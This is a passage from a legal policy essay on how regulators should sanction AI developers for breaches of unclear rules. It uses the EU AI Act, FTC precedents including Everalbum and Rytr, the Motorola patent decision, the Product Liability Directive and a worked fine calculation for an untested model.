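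An order to delete data and algorithms can be a much more severe sanction than a fine. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that it accused of misleading customers about face recognition and of keeping the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the face recognition algorithms it had developed with customers' photos, but it paid no fine.

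Deletion makes sense when a company would otherwise keep the proceeds of a breach. It makes much less sense for a missing safety test, which the developer can still run. Deletion is also irreversible, which is a serious drawback if a court later interprets the unclear rule in the developer's favour.

### Orders and commitments under the AI Act

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from the developer of a general-purpose model, though a developer that ignores a request risks a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 doesn't require intention or negligence, so the Commission can correct a developer that misread the law in good faith.

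For the missing hacking test, however, a literal reading suggests that ordering the developer to reduce a risk may take more work than the harsher measure of fining it. The Commission's power to order compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU, but the duty to evaluate an advanced model is in Article 55. The Commission can order the developer to reduce a risk only after an official evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It could fine the developer for negligently breaching Article 55 without any such evaluation.

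The Commission can avoid this problem through a structured dialogue, in which the developer of an advanced model can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the law. The developer might promise to test the January model within a month and every later model before release.

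Nobody would then decide whether the law had required the test in January. That suits a developer with an uncertain case, but its competitors would still not know what the law required. If the developer broke its promise, the European Commission could reopen the proceedings under the implementing regulation it adopted in July 2026.

The same regulation allows the Commission to act against a danger before settling the legal question. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, it can keep a model off the market because a breach looks likely at first sight. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that in September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, publicly raised the possibility of a recall when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Article 93 doesn't mention deletion, so a developer that withdrew its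 model could apparently go on using it internally.

Fines leave more room for argument about what the developer should have known, because Article 101 allows them only for intentional or negligent breaches. Even if the developer was negligent, the European Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a developer that appeals because the law was unclear could end up paying more.

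Article 101 doesn't list unclear law as a separate ground for reducing a fine, so a developer has to argue that the lack of clarity means it wasn't negligent, or that its negligence wasn't grave. Suppose two developers skipped the hacking test, but one had tried a cheaper method and written down why it thought this was enough. That developer has a fair chance of paying nothing, even if the Commission now considers the method inadequate. The other can say only that the rule was vague, which doesn't explain why it did nothing.

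### Motorola's breach without a fine

The European Commission used one of the middle options in a dispute over mobile phones. Phones have to follow common technical standards to work with a network, so a company whose patent covers part of a standard could shut its rivals out. To prevent this, standards bodies ask patent owners to promise licences on fair terms. Motorola had made this promise for a patent on mobile data, but it still sought a ban on Apple's products in the German courts. It enforced the ban even though Apple had offered in October 2011 to take a licence and let a court set the price.

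In April 2014 the European Commission decided that Motorola had abused a dominant position for almost eight months. It ordered Motorola not to do anything similar again and to eliminate any remaining effects, such as a term in Apple's settlement that let Motorola end the licence if Apple challenged Motorola's patents.

The Commission imposed no fine, for two reasons "taken in combination". No EU decision or judgment had dealt with whether a patent owner in Motorola's position could seek such a ban, and national courts had reached different conclusions. A court in The Hague had explicitly rejected the German courts' approach. In a memo published the same day, the European Commission (2014) said it could waive a fine in exceptional cases.

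The decision also stated that a lack of precedents doesn't by itself prevent a fine, and three years later the Commission fined Google for a novel abuse. Motorola's case probably differed because judges had disagreed about the law. German judges had granted the ban, so at least one court had accepted Motorola's view. An AI developer would have a comparable argument if two national authorities had given opposite answers about the same practice, and a weaker one if no authority had considered it.

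Because Motorola had stopped in May 2012, the Commission had to justify ruling on the case. Its reasons included the lack of any EU decision on the question and the number of companies fighting over similar patents. The gap in the law therefore gave the Commission a reason to publish a ruling as well as a reason not to impose a fine, and after the ruling other patent owners could no longer claim that they had not been told.

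Deborah Bould, a patent lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggested that the Commission also held back because the Court of Justice was already considering the same issues in a dispute between Huawei and ZTE. The 2015 judgment in that case was the first on the subject from the EU's highest court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Huawei Injunctions Standard Essential Patents*. It was sensible to wait for that judgment before fining anyone, since a court that disagreed could have cancelled the fine.

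The European Commission closed a similar case against Samsung, *Case AT.39939* (2014), on the day of the Motorola decision. Samsung committed not to seek such bans in Europe for five years against companies that accepted a set procedure for agreeing a licence. Its commitments thus gave other patent owners a practical way to follow the principle set out in the Motorola decision.

The Commission may find it harder to treat an AI developer as it treated Motorola. EU competition law expressly allows it to declare that a company broke the law in the past if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, but Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act don't mention such a declaration. The Commission could instead describe the January release in guidance and explain why similar releases would breach the Act. A token fine would be more formal, but the Commission would first have to show negligence, which is difficult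 when the rule was unclear.

### Why the FTC's first case is often a warning

In the United States, Congress wrote some of this restraint into the statute. The general ban on unfair or deceptive practices doesn't provide for a civil penalty the first time a company breaks it, unless the company has also violated something more specific, as Faegre Drinker's *FTC Revives Penalty Offense Authority to Issue Notices Concerning Endorsements* (2021) explains. In a memo on its own powers, the FTC (2025) describes the main ways to obtain one:

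- The company breaks a final order that already binds it.
- The company breaks a trade regulation rule, which defines a particular unfair or deceptive practice, and it knew or had good reason to know that the rule prohibited its conduct.
- The company does something that the FTC condemned in a contested case against somebody else, and it actually knew that this was unlawful.

All three require some form of prior warning. The FTC can establish knowledge in the last situation by sending companies a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which lists conduct it has already ruled unlawful. A company that receives the notice and continues the listed conduct can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. One existing notice covers product claims that a company can't support. A developer that received it and then advertised a hacking test it had never run might face a fine in its first case.

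If the FTC's current inquiry into frontier developers ended in a consent order with one company, only that company would risk fines for breaking it. A decision after a full hearing could expose the other developers to fines too, once they knew about it, but companies have good reasons to settle before then.

Even compensation through the FTC depends partly on how clear the wrong was. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned a $1.27 billion order the FTC had won against a payday lender, because the provision the agency had relied on allowed only injunctions. The FTC can still seek money for consumers after obtaining an administrative order, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Customers harmed by a novel practice that nobody recognised as dishonest may therefore get nothing this way.

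For an honest mistake about a broad statute, an order backed by fines seems a reasonable first sanction. People who want later penalties would object that this lets a company commit one breach with little penalty, and that a frontier model may be obsolete before its developer commits a second. Their objection is a good one if the first breach causes serious harm.

### Rytr's order lasted a year

An agency can also misjudge its first case, or change its mind about it. Rytr sells an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, and its records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving others the means to deceive consumers. Rytr settled by agreeing to stop offering a service for writing reviews, and the FTC finalised the order that December.

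The agency set the order aside on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action to implement the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told it to reconsider orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new leadership concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation. The complaint didn't allege that anyone had published the reviews, or that Rytr knew its customers were using them to deceive people. The tool also had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit.

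Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the agency by then, had voted against the order in 2024. He argued in his dissent that its legal theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters. That goes a little far, since those tools can't generate plausible reviews in bulk. But the lack of any allegation about what Rytr knew was a real weakness in a case about helping others to deceive.

The FTC banned Rytr's conduct and later lifted the ban, though neither the statute nor the facts in the complaint had changed. That is a reason to start with a sanction that a later authority can reverse. The FTC could not have restored a model it had ordered Rytr to destroy.

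The reversal also makes a first case less useful as a warning. A competitor that dropped its own review tool in January 2025 as a precaution lost a year of sales because of a theory that the agency then abandoned. Settlements are especially unreliable as warnings because no court has tested their reasoning.

### Who pays when nobody was at fault

Sparing a developer a fine does not help the people its model has harmed. Suppose an AI agent deletes a family's photographs because of a defect that the developer's engineers could not reasonably have anticipated. Nobody deserves blame, but either the family or the developer has to bear the loss.

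The EU's new Product Liability Directive mostly puts such losses on the developer. It covers products that companies first place on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old law covered only products released before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on the day itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) made the new law apply a day earlier.

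The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, software counts as a product however a company supplies it, so an agent that runs on the developer's own servers is a product too.

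Uncertainty about a safety rule matters less here than it does for a fine. If the family shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court presumes a defect. If the requirement was unclear, the family can point to an obvious malfunction instead. The court must also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

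The developer has a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence doesn't cover uncertainty about the law, so if researchers had already described the problem, the developer can't rely on the fact that its regulator hadn't yet published guidance. The defence also seems to depend on what people learn while the developer still controls the product, so it might succeed for damage in January and fail for damage in May.

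Member states may remove this defence, either by keeping existing national rules or by making new ones for particular kinds of product. There is a good case for removing it, because the developer can prepare for such losses in a way the family could not. If one customer in 10,000 loses photographs worth €2,000, the developer can cover the loss by charging each customer 20 cents more.

However, it is hard to price or insure a danger nobody has imagined, and a company that fears unlimited claims might hold back a useful product. These problems seem a better reason for sharing the largest losses than for leaving them with the victims. The Directive lets member states set up schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate people who can't recover damages from anyone.

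Many victims of frontier AI will still fall outside the Directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, lost private data and damage to property not used exclusively for work. Hugging Face could not use the Directive to recover the costs of the attack in July. A model released in January 2026 also stays under the old law unless a substantial modification or update later brings it under the new one (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

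### One release from January to September

The four positions lead to different sanctions as the developer learns more. Suppose it releases a model on 1 January without a hacking test. The law already requires "appropriate measures" against serious risks for as long as a model is on sale. The regulator can impose fines throughout, unlike the European Commission in the AI Act's first year.

On 1 April the regulator publishes guidance that appropriate measures include the test. On 1 July it sends the developer a formal notice that its model still hasn't had the test. By 1 September the developer has completed the test and fixed the weaknesses it revealed.

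| Period | No penalty without a clear rule | Existing duties were enough | Later penalties are needed | Leniency for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | No fine | Fine if the developer never looked into hacking | Fine if experts already knew the danger and how to test for it | No fine if the developer shares what it knows |
| April to June | Fine only if the guidance was precise and left time to comply | Fine | Fine | Reduced fine if the developer reports the missing test itself |
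| July and August | Fine | Larger fine | Fine | Fine only if the developer stalls |
| From September | No fine | No fine | No fine | No fine |

Suppose the regulator charges €1 million for each month of breach, leaving aside any increase for ignoring the notice. A defender of the strict position would fine the developer €2 million, for July and August. If the April guidance was precise and a month was enough to organise the test, the period would start in May and the fine would be €4 million.

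Those who think existing duties were enough would fine the developer €8 million if it had never looked into hacking. If it had tried another reasonable method before April, they would leave out the first three months and fine it €5 million. Defenders of later penalties would also fine it €8 million or €5 million, depending on what experts knew in January. But they have less reason to raise the monthly rate after the notice, because they want developers to pay for the risk they create, and an untested model was just as dangerous in February as in August.

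A supporter of leniency would first look at how the developer behaved. It didn't come forward before the notice, so it can't claim a reward for self-reporting. If it then worked on the test as fast as it could, a regulator following tit-for-tat might not fine it. If it spent July arguing and started work in August, the same regulator would fine it €1 million for the month's delay, and more if it had hidden what it knew.

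The four positions have more in common than these amounts suggest. All four allow the April guidance and a binding order in July, and all support fining a developer that stalled after the notice. All are also compatible with compensating a person injured in February, regardless of the fine.

People disagree most about the €3 million for January to March. A finding of breach without a fine would partly answer the strict objection, although the developer could still complain of damage to its reputation. It would also satisfy some people who think existing duties were enough, provided the developer had made some attempt to assess the danger. Defenders of later penalties would be least satisfied, because the developer would keep the money it saved by not testing.

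Several of these answers could change if an engineer had warned the developer's managers in mid-January that criminals were using the model to break into company networks. Anyone relying on existing duties would then have a strong case for a fine from that day. Defenders of later penalties would no longer need to ask what outside experts knew. A defender of the strict position could still reply that the managers knew about the danger but not which measures the law required, though that would be a poor excuse for taking none. A supporter of leniency would ask whether the managers had passed the warning on to the regulator.
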